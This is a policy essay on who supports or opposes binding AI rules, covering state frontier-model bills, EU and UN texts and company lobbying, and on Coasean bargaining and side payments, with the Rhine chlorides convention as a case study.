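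Agreements between two neighbours are a poorer guide to restraining AI than worldwide ones. Most international river basins have only two countries in them, so one treaty can cover everybody who takes the water. If two AI developers agreed to wait, their agreement would not cover others only months behind. The Montreal Protocol is a closer model because it is worldwide, but it had advantages that AI lacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available substitutes, and money and technology for poorer countries. It adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

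The lesson from water and pollution that applies least to AI is that an actor's present position determines what it wants. A country at the top of a river will stay there, but a leading AI developer can fall behind, and its attitude to a limit should depend on how likely it thinks that is. Developers and states that could each lead next can offer one another the same restraint they want in return. Countries with no prospect of leading can't offer that, so, like downstream countries, they need to pay for restraint or link it to other issues.

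## Who has opposed and who has sought binding rules on AI

Since 2024, companies and governments have had to take sides on a series of AI laws, treaties and declarations. Their choices partly test the four views of first movers' incentives, because those views lead to different predictions.

| View | First movers | Followers | Host states | Risk bearers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others bear the risk | Oppose binding limits | Oppose them too, if others bear their harm as well | Oppose them | Seek them |
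| First movers fear being held back alone | Oppose limits that miss their rivals, accept common ones | Accept common limits, preferably after catching up | Refuse unless rival states join | Seek them |
| Limits protect a lead | Seek rules that weigh more on followers | Oppose those rules | Favour limits on foreign rivals | Some back the leaders' rules for reasons of their own |
| First movers are right to refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Disagree, because delay would hurt some of them |

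A first mover that fights a law might be protecting a profit made at other people's risk, or it might be right that the law would do more harm than good. Its conduct fits both explanations. How the people bearing the risk act is more informative, because some of them should also object if the law would hurt them.

### Positions on named laws

Four American state bills provide most of the evidence on companies. They apply to "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable ones.

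| Measure | What it asks of developers | In favour | Against, or seeking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and possible court orders before any harm | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A recognised way of complying with the AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral; xAI in part | Meta |
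| SB 53, California, 2025 | Public safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic; OpenAI eventually | Trade groups |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | As signed, similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic, in its final form | Leading the Future, a political fund |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly outside audits | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, a trade group |
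| Federal override of state AI laws | Nothing by itself | OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2025 | Anthropic, unless the federal law is as strict |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary controls and audits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft did not sign |

The bills differ in strictness, so a company could oppose one and support another without contradicting itself. SB 1047 would have let California go to court to stop a dangerous release, and the first version of the RAISE Act would have let New York do the same. The state laws that governors signed mainly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report accidents. Support for these laws is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a delay of several months. Signing the Accord is weaker evidence still, because it has no penalties and companies that disagree about almost every law signed it.

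### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to test whether the models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or attack infrastructure. The state senate passed it 32 to 1. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), no other AI bill in the state that year attracted as much hostility from technology companies and investors.

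Google told lawmakers that a California bill to regulate AI would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop the technology. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a legislative committee listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was neutral but preferred a national law.

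Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if the law might hold them responsible for what other people did with the software. In a letter to Wiener, it complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A developer that cannot recall its model has more to fear from liability than one that only sells access. In the worked example's terms, the bill threatened to raise *s* more for Meta than for most of its rivals. Meta's opposition therefore supports the view that developers resist when they would have to pay for harm to others.

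Meta could reply that users of free models also receive most of the benefit. Mozilla and the open-source developers Hugging Face and EleutherAI, none of which had a leading model to protect, sent California's lawmakers a joint letter of concern (Mozilla, 2024).

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It wanted federal rules, partly because state laws might weaken the United States in its competition with China. The letter endorsed three bills then before Congress that, as OpenAI described them, would have required nothing of developers. They would have backed a government institute for AI safety, widened access to research computing and trained more workers in AI.

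SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's large American rivals too, so fear of being held back alone could explain OpenAI's opposition only if the company was worried about foreign rivals. Its letter opposing the bill is also consistent with wanting to avoid any binding limit.

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the committee handling the bill that it did not support the text but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It accepted that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it wanted developers to decide what went into their own safety plans and the state to drop a proposed new agency. Under its proposal, before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies that failed to publish or follow a plan or lied about it. If a company's poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

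Anthropic's proposal would have left the release decision with the developer and relied on liability to influence it. As the earlier examples showed, liability restrains a company least when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Anthropic was therefore asking for a weaker limit on the disasters it was worried about, although it also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good detailed rules.

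The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that legislators made many of the changes and that Wiener said they had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. On the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. CCIA (2024), a trade association, and its allies complained that the amendments left most of their concerns unaddressed, including what they called "untenable liability risks".

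Two developers of similar models reached opposite conclusions about the same bill on the same day. Their commercial positions were not identical, but rank alone does not easily explain the disagreement. Musk's support also fits poorly with the view that followers oppose rules that protect the leaders. His company xAI was behind at the time, yet he wrote that California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about AI for years, and a rich company could easily have paid to comply.

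Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The laws that passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much narrower bill. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

Much of this resembles what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. It had asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, for companies to write their own plans, and for whistleblower protections that excluded contractors. SB 53 includes all three but has no equivalent of the shared liability central to Anthropic's proposal, so the company got the lighter duties without the main penalty it had offered in exchange.

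An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what legislators gave up to satisfy opponents. They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Legislators also let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public, as long as they send the state confidential summaries.

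Anthropic was the only leading developer listed as a supporter of the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were not listed on either side. The opponents were business associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it changed.

Anthropic (2025) argued in its endorsement of the bill that developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a law would create a "level playing field". This is the reasoning we would expect if first movers want limits to bind their rivals. Anthropic also welcomed the exemption for small companies, which is evidence that it did not want to burden them. It could still have gained an advantage over large rivals, because a company that already publishes its plans has little to change when a law requires publication,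 and Anthropic said the bill would formalise things it was already doing.

CCIA, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce came closer to asking for a rule that would burden followers. They objected that the bill applied to developers based on their size instead of the danger of their models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. If legislators had agreed, more small developers would have had to comply. But the objection is reasonable on safety grounds, and the associations also wanted lower penalties and more time to correct mistakes, so they may just have been collecting arguments against the bill.

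New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than the version the governor signed in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed earlier that year required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the state's attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The signed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The bill also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law after these changes. A company might have behaved this way whether it wanted the weakest possible law or objected only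 to bad drafting.

### Illinois and OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's conduct in Illinois in the spring of 2026 is harder to explain by a single motive. In April it backed SB 3444, which would shield a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that this protection extended to disasters involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this.

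OpenAI said that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill with provisions on safety plans, incident reports and liability for harm to children.

Such a shield could change a release decision. In the worked example, a developer that bore half of the expected harm would lose 6 and gain 4 from early release, so it would wait. If court awards made up 4 of the 6 and the shield removed them, the developer would lose only 2 and would release early. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is among the best evidence for the view that developers want others to bear the risk, especially because the bill removed liability only for the largest disasters.

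By May, however, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will need yearly independent audits from January 2028, and the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and its own plan, but will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

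Anthropic supported SB 315 too. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised by the company's endorsement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

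Politico attributes OpenAI's change to the deadlock in Congress. Unable to get a friendly federal law, the company began lobbying for similar laws in enough states to form a national standard, a plan that its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois have in effect already created such a standard. OpenAI was probably choosing between one set of state duties and many, since it was no longer likely to avoid them altogether. If so, its endorsement is weaker evidence that it wants regulation than the same endorsement would have been in 2024.

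Audits still go further than anything California had enacted, and OpenAI could have stayed silent and left TechNet to oppose them. It also supported a California bill on the safety of children who use chatbots, as OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in August. That bill concerns harm to a company's own users, which can drive customers away even without a law, so under the first view we would expect less resistance to it than to liability for catastrophes.

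### Federal and European rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all tried to replace state laws with federal ones. A company that fears being restricted while its competitors are not has a respectable reason to want this, since a federal law covers the whole country. But overriding state laws without imposing federal duties would only remove a limit, so it matters what federal duties the company proposes instead.

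In March 2025 OpenAI offered very little, proposing that developers who voluntarily let the federal government review their models be protected from state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). That August, Lehane made a similar proposal in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and to exempt small developers from duties that larger ones could more easily bear.

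The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have made a promise instead of accepting a binding duty. The European code, by contrast, is backed by the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral, a French company trailing the leading developers, signed, but its chief executive had also joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act. That request fits the complaint that rules burden followers most, although some of the executives ran large companies with no plans to build a leading model.

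Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules (*Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules*). By July 2026, OpenAI was describing state laws as a foundation for national ones (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane, 2026). Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation.

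*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five companies now ask for. Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and would accept a federal override of state laws only if the federal law was at least as strict as its own proposal. OpenAI wants an existing federal centre to become the government's main testing body, but has not said whether that body should be able to stop a release. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government, and would not give officials a general power to block models.

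Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license both advanced models and the data centres used to train them. Meta rejects review before release and says that delaying release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

All five proposals would also apply to a company's American rivals, but they range from a power to block releases to no review before release. This range suggests that fear of being restrained while rivals are not isn't the only obstacle to agreement. Some executives may fear foreign rivals more than others do. They may also disagree about how dangerous the models are, in which case a common rule would not satisfy all of them.

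### Lobbying and political money

A company can endorse a law while an association it helps fund opposes it. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which was lobbying against SB 1047. Transformer cautions that members do not necessarily agree with all of their association's positions, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that a member can openly disagree. But an association lets a company resist a law without doing so in its own name, so a company that records no position on a register is not necessarily neutral.

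ArcaMax reports that Meta spent $219,800 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Far larger sums go into elections. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes two "super PACs" (funds that may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns) that opponents of AI regulation started that year. Meta created one for California. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the other, Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

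Brockman donated as an individual, but his donations make it harder to believe that OpenAI's endorsements fully reflect what its leaders want. Leading the Future says it favours a national framework over a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI made the same argument against SB 1047.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This cost far more than signing a letter and gave other companies no reason to be grateful. The laws at issue exempted small developers, and Anthropic's strongest rivals could afford to comply with them. These facts weaken the objection that $20 million is a small price for a law that would protect Anthropic's lead.

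### Whether positions follow rank

OpenAI's changes of position on AI regulation don't coincide with gaining or losing the lead, which is evidence against the idea that a company's place in the race determines what it wants. In May 2023, with GPT-4 well ahead, Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, sought protection from state laws in 2025 and supported audits in May 2026. By Epoch AI's scores, it ranked first for almost all of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, so it took opposite positions on state regulation without losing the lead.

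The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the endorsement of SB 315 either, because the attack came later, in July. It may have influenced OpenAI's September call for mandatory national rules.

Anthropic supported stricter rules as it grew. In 2024, when its revenue was $386 million, it opposed enforcing rules before any harm had occurred. In 2026, when its revenue in a single quarter was more than forty times that amount, it asked for an agency that could block releases. A company protecting a lead might do the same. However, Anthropic had written in August 2024 that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once developers knew better what worked. It wrote this before it knew where it would rank among its competitors, and its 2026 request roughly fit that timeline.

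Meta fell behind after 2024 and still opposes review before release. This fits the view that limits protect leaders, but Meta objected just as much when its open models were among the best. Microsoft is hard to classify as a leader or a follower because it sells computing power and other companies' models as well as its own.

With so few companies, the convictions of three or four executives could explain most of the pattern. The successive state bills also involved many of the same lobbyists and much of the same text, so they are not independent tests. The record is enough to reject the claim that first movers always oppose binding rules, but too limited to measure how much a company's rank matters.

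### States at summits and the United Nations

Governments have mostly negotiated texts that bind nobody.

| Text | Binding? | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | Signed | Did not sign | Britain and the EU signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Refused | Signed | France and India signed; Britain refused |
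| Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | No | Voted against | Voted in favour | 117 votes in favour and 2 against in all |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | No | Signed | Signed | More than 80 states and organisations endorsed it |
| US–China dialogue on AI, September 2026 | No | Agreed | Agreed | Did not take part |

The Council of Europe's convention is the exception. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national defence and lets each state decide how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States, home to first movers in AI, was thus willing to sign a binding treaty that imposed few obligations on its developers. It signed under President Biden but has not ratified the treaty.

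Five months later, under President Trump, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and safe and had no legal force. American developers' competitive position had changed little by then, so the change of government explains the refusal better than any change in who would bear the harm. The United States then signed the Delhi declaration, which concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary cooperation.

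Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but it complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. A state can refuse to sign because it finds a text too weak, which is also why Pakistan abstained on the Watercourses Convention.

China has signed or supported most of the texts that the United Nations and the summits have offered. It is behind the United States in AI, so one would expect it to welcome talks that might slow the leader. But the texts it accepted would not have slowed China either. Axios and The Express Tribune reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Americans call a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither report describes a limit on development.

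The UN panel can only assess evidence and report on it. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members, while European allies voted in favour. An American official had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Because the panel cannot restrain anyone, American opposition seems to reflect more than a calculation about one release. The government may expect weak institutions to become stronger, or it may dislike the United Nations for other reasons.

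States without leading AI developers have sought a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. More than 120 of these states support negotiating one, while the United States and Russia, which both develop such weapons, have resisted. The pattern is similar on shared rivers. No comparable group has formed to demand a binding limit on the release of general models. This is probably because a small country's hospitals and businesses may want the newest model, while the country gains nothing from another country's autonomous weapons.

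### The public

Organised groups that claim to speak for the public generally want binding rules. Unions, children's advocates and consumer groups registered support for SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill weakened, even though businesses outside the AI industry can also suffer from an AI accident. Firms that expect to use AI may have put cheap and early access ahead of protection, or may have opposed regulation out of habit.

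In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. The question did not include any trade-offs, so people could ask for more regulation without giving anything up.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This counts somewhat against the view that binding limits would hurt the people they are meant to protect, since few of those people seem to think so. But the question combined data security, which already affects most people, with the risk of catastrophe, and it did not cover what respondents would want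 if China did not slow down.

People outside the United States have no vote over the governments that host the leading AI developers. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The European Union, the most trusted of the three, hosts the fewest leading developers and has the least power to stop a release elsewhere.

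## What those who bear the risk can offer or threaten

People and governments that cannot pass a law to restrain a foreign developer may still be able to pay it to wait, or make early release expensive. In the worked example, the developer gains $1 billion by releasing early and everyone else loses $9 billion. If the others paid it $5 billion to wait, the developer would be $4 billion better off than if it had released early, and the others would lose $5 billion instead of $9 billion. Any payment between $1 billion and $9 billion leaves both sides better off.

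### Coase's bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase described a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy the crops. A third animal would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, he keeps the third animal only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up that money if he keeps it. The herd is the same size either way, and the law determines only which of them pays the other.

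The developer's choice works the same way. If it had to pay for the full harm of 12, it would lose 2 by releasing early, so it would wait and earn 6. If it bears only a quarter of the harm, the others can pay it to wait. Many people would think it unfair to pay a company not to endanger them, but that is a separate question from whether the payment would work.

Coase added that the farmer would never pay more than the cost of a fence. Suppose banks and hospitals could protect everyone outside the company from the new model by spending $2 billion on security. They would pay the developer at most $2 billion to hold back, which is still enough for a deal. If the protection cost only $500 million, they would buy it and let the developer go ahead.

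### Why the deal fails

Coase called bargaining without costs "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it.

Suppose a loss of $9 billion is spread evenly over 90 parties, so that each loses $100 million. None of them would pay $1 billion alone to prevent it. Eleven could split the payment at about $91 million each, but they would gain only about $9 million apiece, while the other 79 would each save $100 million without paying, so every party would rather be one of the 79. If all 90 shared the cost, each would pay only about $11 million, but any of them could still refuse and hope the others covered its share.

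If nine million victims each lose $1,000, each could gain at most about $890 on average, which wouldn't buy much legal advice. Coase suggested that the government might regulate a factory directly when its smoke harms "a vast number of people". But no government has authority over both a developer in California and a hospital in Kenya. The nearest equivalent is a treaty, which governments must also bargain over.

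Payment becomes less attractive as the number of developers grows. If one early release is enough to cause all the damage, and nine developers would each gain 1 from releasing, together they would want at least 9 to wait, which is everything the others stand to save. Coase considered a cattle-raiser who enlarges his herd so that the farmer will pay him more to shrink it, and thought this would not affect the final size of the herd. With AI, generous payments might attract new developers who also expect to be paid.

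Disagreement about the harm doesn't always prevent a deal, but doubt among those who would have to pay is more of an obstacle than doubt at the developer. A developer that puts total expected harm at 4 instead of 12 expects to bear only 1, so it asks for at least 3 to hold back. People who believe the harm is 12 would pay that, but those who put it at 3 expect to lose only 2.25 and would refuse, even if the true figure is 12.

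A promise to wait is also worth little if nobody can check it. The others could hold back the payment, *P*, until the year was over, and keep it if they caught the developer cheating. If *d* is the probability of catching it, cheating gains the developer 1 and costs it *dP* on average. It keeps its promise when

*dP* > 1.

A larger payment can make up for weaker inspection. With a payment of 2, inspectors must catch cheating more than half the time, while with a payment of 5, more than a fifth of the time is enough. A public release is easy to detect anyway, but secret use inside the company is not.

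*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes similar obstacles to a bargain over lost spending. In the paper's model, a company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but its former workers buy less from every company in the market. Each company therefore automates more than is good for the companies as a group.

Suppose automating a task saves one of ten companies 50 cents but costs the industry 40 cents in sales, and installation costs rise as a company automates more. With plausible values for these costs, each company in the model automates 46% of its tasks, although 10% would be best for them all. If five companies agree to act as one, they cut back only to 30%, because half of the sales they would save belong to the other five, which stay at 46%.

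An agreement among all ten companies would not last either, because each would earn more by breaking it whatever the others did, and its rivals could not observe how much it had automated. Bargaining between a company and its own workers doesn't help much, because other companies bear most of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that free negotiation would not solve the problem and that only a tax on automation would fully correct it. A tax authority can also demand records that rivals never see.

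A pact to delay AI releases would face the same trouble with outsiders and hidden cheating. But it might be easier to sustain, because in the middle range of danger that Fudenberg and Koh identified, a developer prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to.

### Reciprocity, rewards and coercion

When one state harms others and isn't harmed in return, states tend to link an agreement to rewards or penalties on another issue. Mitchell and Keilbach argue that victims tend to threaten penalties if they are stronger than the state harming them, and to offer rewards if they are weaker. Their cases are whaling, the ozone layer and the Rhine.

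Whaling countries first agreed to reciprocal limits because each suffered when the others caught too many whales. Countries could opt out of particular quotas, and some quotas ended up binding only those that did not hunt the species covered. The dispute later shifted from how many whales to catch to whether anyone should catch them. Countries that had given up whaling could no longer offer to reduce their own catch in exchange for others doing the same, and the United States turned to economic threats.

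To protect the ozone layer, industrial countries limited their own ozone-depleting chemicals on condition that others did the same. Trade restrictions would not have deterred China and India, because their potential home markets were so large, so industrial countries agreed to help pay for the change.

If AI follows this pattern, most countries without leading developers will have to pay the United States or China because they are too weak to threaten either. The Rhine is the best test of how well such payments work.

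### The Rhine salt agreement

The Rhine flows from Switzerland past France and through Germany to the Netherlands, which takes about 65% of its fresh water from the river. From 1931, potash mines in Alsace, France, discharged waste salt into the river because heaps of salt beside the mines had contaminated the local groundwater. Dutch water companies found out about the discharges when two of their representatives noticed suspiciously large pipes at a French factory. Salt spoils the taste of drinking water, corrodes pipes and damages greenhouse crops.

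The Netherlands raised the matter internationally in 1948, and a commission of the Rhine states began work in 1950. By 1960 the river was carrying 265 kilograms of chloride a second into the Netherlands, of which 85 came from the mines. The Dutch asked for a freeze at the 1954 level of 225. France and Germany refused, arguing that the Dutch had a salt problem because they lived on a low-lying delta. By 1970 the load was almost 350 kilograms a second.

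Dutch negotiators eventually gave up the principle that the polluter should pay and offered to share the cost. Ministers agreed on how to divide it in 1972, and the states signed the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine against Pollution by Chlorides* in 1976. It required a cut in chloride discharges of 60 kilograms a second, all of it in France. France would make the first 20 by pumping brine deep underground, at a cost of 132 million francs.

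| State | Share of the cost | Millions of francs |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% | 44.9 |
| France | 30% | 39.6 |
| Germany | 30% | 39.6 |
| Switzerland | 6% | 7.9 |

The shares reflected both how much each state polluted and how much it wanted cleaner water. The main victim therefore paid the most, and the state with the mines paid less than a third.

The other states had approved the convention by the end of 1978. In Alsace, residents and local authorities feared that the brine would ruin their groundwater, and in December 1979 the French government decided not to put the convention to parliament. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador. The Dutch and Germans had already paid, and they left their money with France to show that they had not given up. France approved the convention in February 1984, and it took effect in July 1985.

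The drilling then failed because the rock could not absorb enough brine, and protesters occupied a second site. In January 1987 France began to meet the first target by storing salt at the mines and counting a factory closure towards the total. It wanted more than 800 million francs for the next stage. According to the Rhine commission's own account, *The Chlorides Convention*, ministers rejected that stage in October 1988 as too inefficient and too costly. By then Dutch growers were using rainwater and planting hardier crops, a cheaper way to avoid the damage, like the fence in Coase's example of the farmer and the cattle-raiser.

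A new protocol in 1991 required France to store extra salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border rose above 200 milligrams per litre. The states also paid to divert salty water inside the Netherlands away from a lake that supplied drinking water, so some of the Dutch money was now spent there.

France stored less salt than planned and owed its partners a refund, but the French and Dutch governments disagreed about how to calculate it. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Rhine Chlorides Arbitration concerning the Auditing of Accounts (The Netherlands/France)*, a tribunal accepted the Dutch method in March 2004. France repaid about €18 million. The ruling came 73 years after the Dutch had noticed the pipes, when mining in Alsace had ended or was about to.

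The agreement probably did little to reduce the river's salt. Between 1991 and 1998 the mines stored an average of only 3.8 kilograms a second, so most of the decline must have had other causes. This kind of bargain was not unusual, though. The political scientist Shlomi Dinar found that downstream states used side payments in 22 of 27 treaties on one-way pollution.

Payment kept France in the talks, but it did not help the people of Alsace who would have had the brine beneath them. A payment for AI restraint could fail in the same way if it went to the host government and left the developer to bear the loss. The Dutch also looked for another issue on which France needed their help, but on farm policy, the obvious candidate, the two countries were usually on the same side.

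Dutch growers had more success in court. Three of them sued the mines in 1974, and in 1976 the European Court of Justice held that victims could sue where the damage occurred. Dutch courts later ruled in the growers' favour, which put pressure on France that the Dutch government had not been able to apply by itself.

### What they can use on AI developers

| Lever | Who holds it | Has anyone used it on AI? | What weakens it |
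|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | States with many customers, above all the EU | Yes, to set terms of sale | The developer can release elsewhere |
| Chip supplies | The United States and a few of its partners | Yes, mostly by the United States against China | The partners depend on the United States |
| Liability suits | Injured people and firms | Rarely for harm to outsiders | Proof, borders and limited assets |
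| Trade penalties | Large economies | No clear case of delaying a release | Retaliation and large home markets |
| Payments and shared benefits | Rich states, and first movers themselves | Only in proposals | Others may ask for the same |
| Coalitions of middle powers | States without leading developers | For summits, not to force a limit | Members can make separate deals |

The most readily available threat is loss of market access. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it made changes. The threat of losing a bigger market could influence when a developer releases a model. In the worked example, early release brings in 10. Suppose 2 of that would come from the European Union. If the EU closed its market to models released too soon, early release would leave the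 developer with 5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 from waiting. Losing any market worth more than 1 would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

A threat to close a market works only if the developer believes it, and closing the market also hurts the people who wanted to use the model. The developer's government can make threats of its own. Leicht writes that the United States has responded to attempts at regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, with harsh pressure and some success.

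The chip supply chain looks like a stronger source of leverage because it depends on so few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could in principle slow every leading developer at once, but the Netherlands has restricted sales to China at American urging, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Developers can also keep using the chips they already have.

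Some governments have not tried to bargain over chips even when they had reason to. The United States drew up a plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to the best chips. Leicht observes that India did not fight its place in the second tier and that the EU accepted having its members split between tiers. He takes this as a sign that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

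Chips could also help with checking promises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check how owners used the rest. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be disastrous if anyone builds it soon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely the bottlenecks in chip supply are to loosen.

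Liability suits were useful on the Rhine because they don't require a government to act. But the growers could identify the mines, measure the salt and rely on a European agreement about which courts could hear their case. Victims of AI often can't do any of these things, as Tran's examples showed.

Trade penalties work best when the state imposing them is stronger than its target, but the states most worried about foreign AI are mostly weaker than the two leaders, the United States and China. The United States could threaten a small whaling country at little cost to itself. If a small country put tariffs on American goods to delay a model, the tariffs would do the United States little harm, and it could easily retaliate. It also has a large market of its own, as China and India did in the ozone talks. Penalties are more likely to work once the leading states agree. Scher and colleagues propose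 that a coalition led by the United States and China sanction countries that refuse to join.

The same coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined. The first movers would provide these benefits to everyone else, whereas on the Rhine the victims paid. The benefits would help to bring in a reluctant follower but would give the leader no reason to stop.

To persuade the United States, other countries would probably have to offer something unrelated to AI. Leicht suggests that the United States might want manufacturing, military bases, intelligence or help with export controls. He doubts that this would be enough, because it has been unwilling to make even minor concessions to its allies in return for modest help. It also needs little from other countries on AI itself, since it could regulate its developers through its own institutions.

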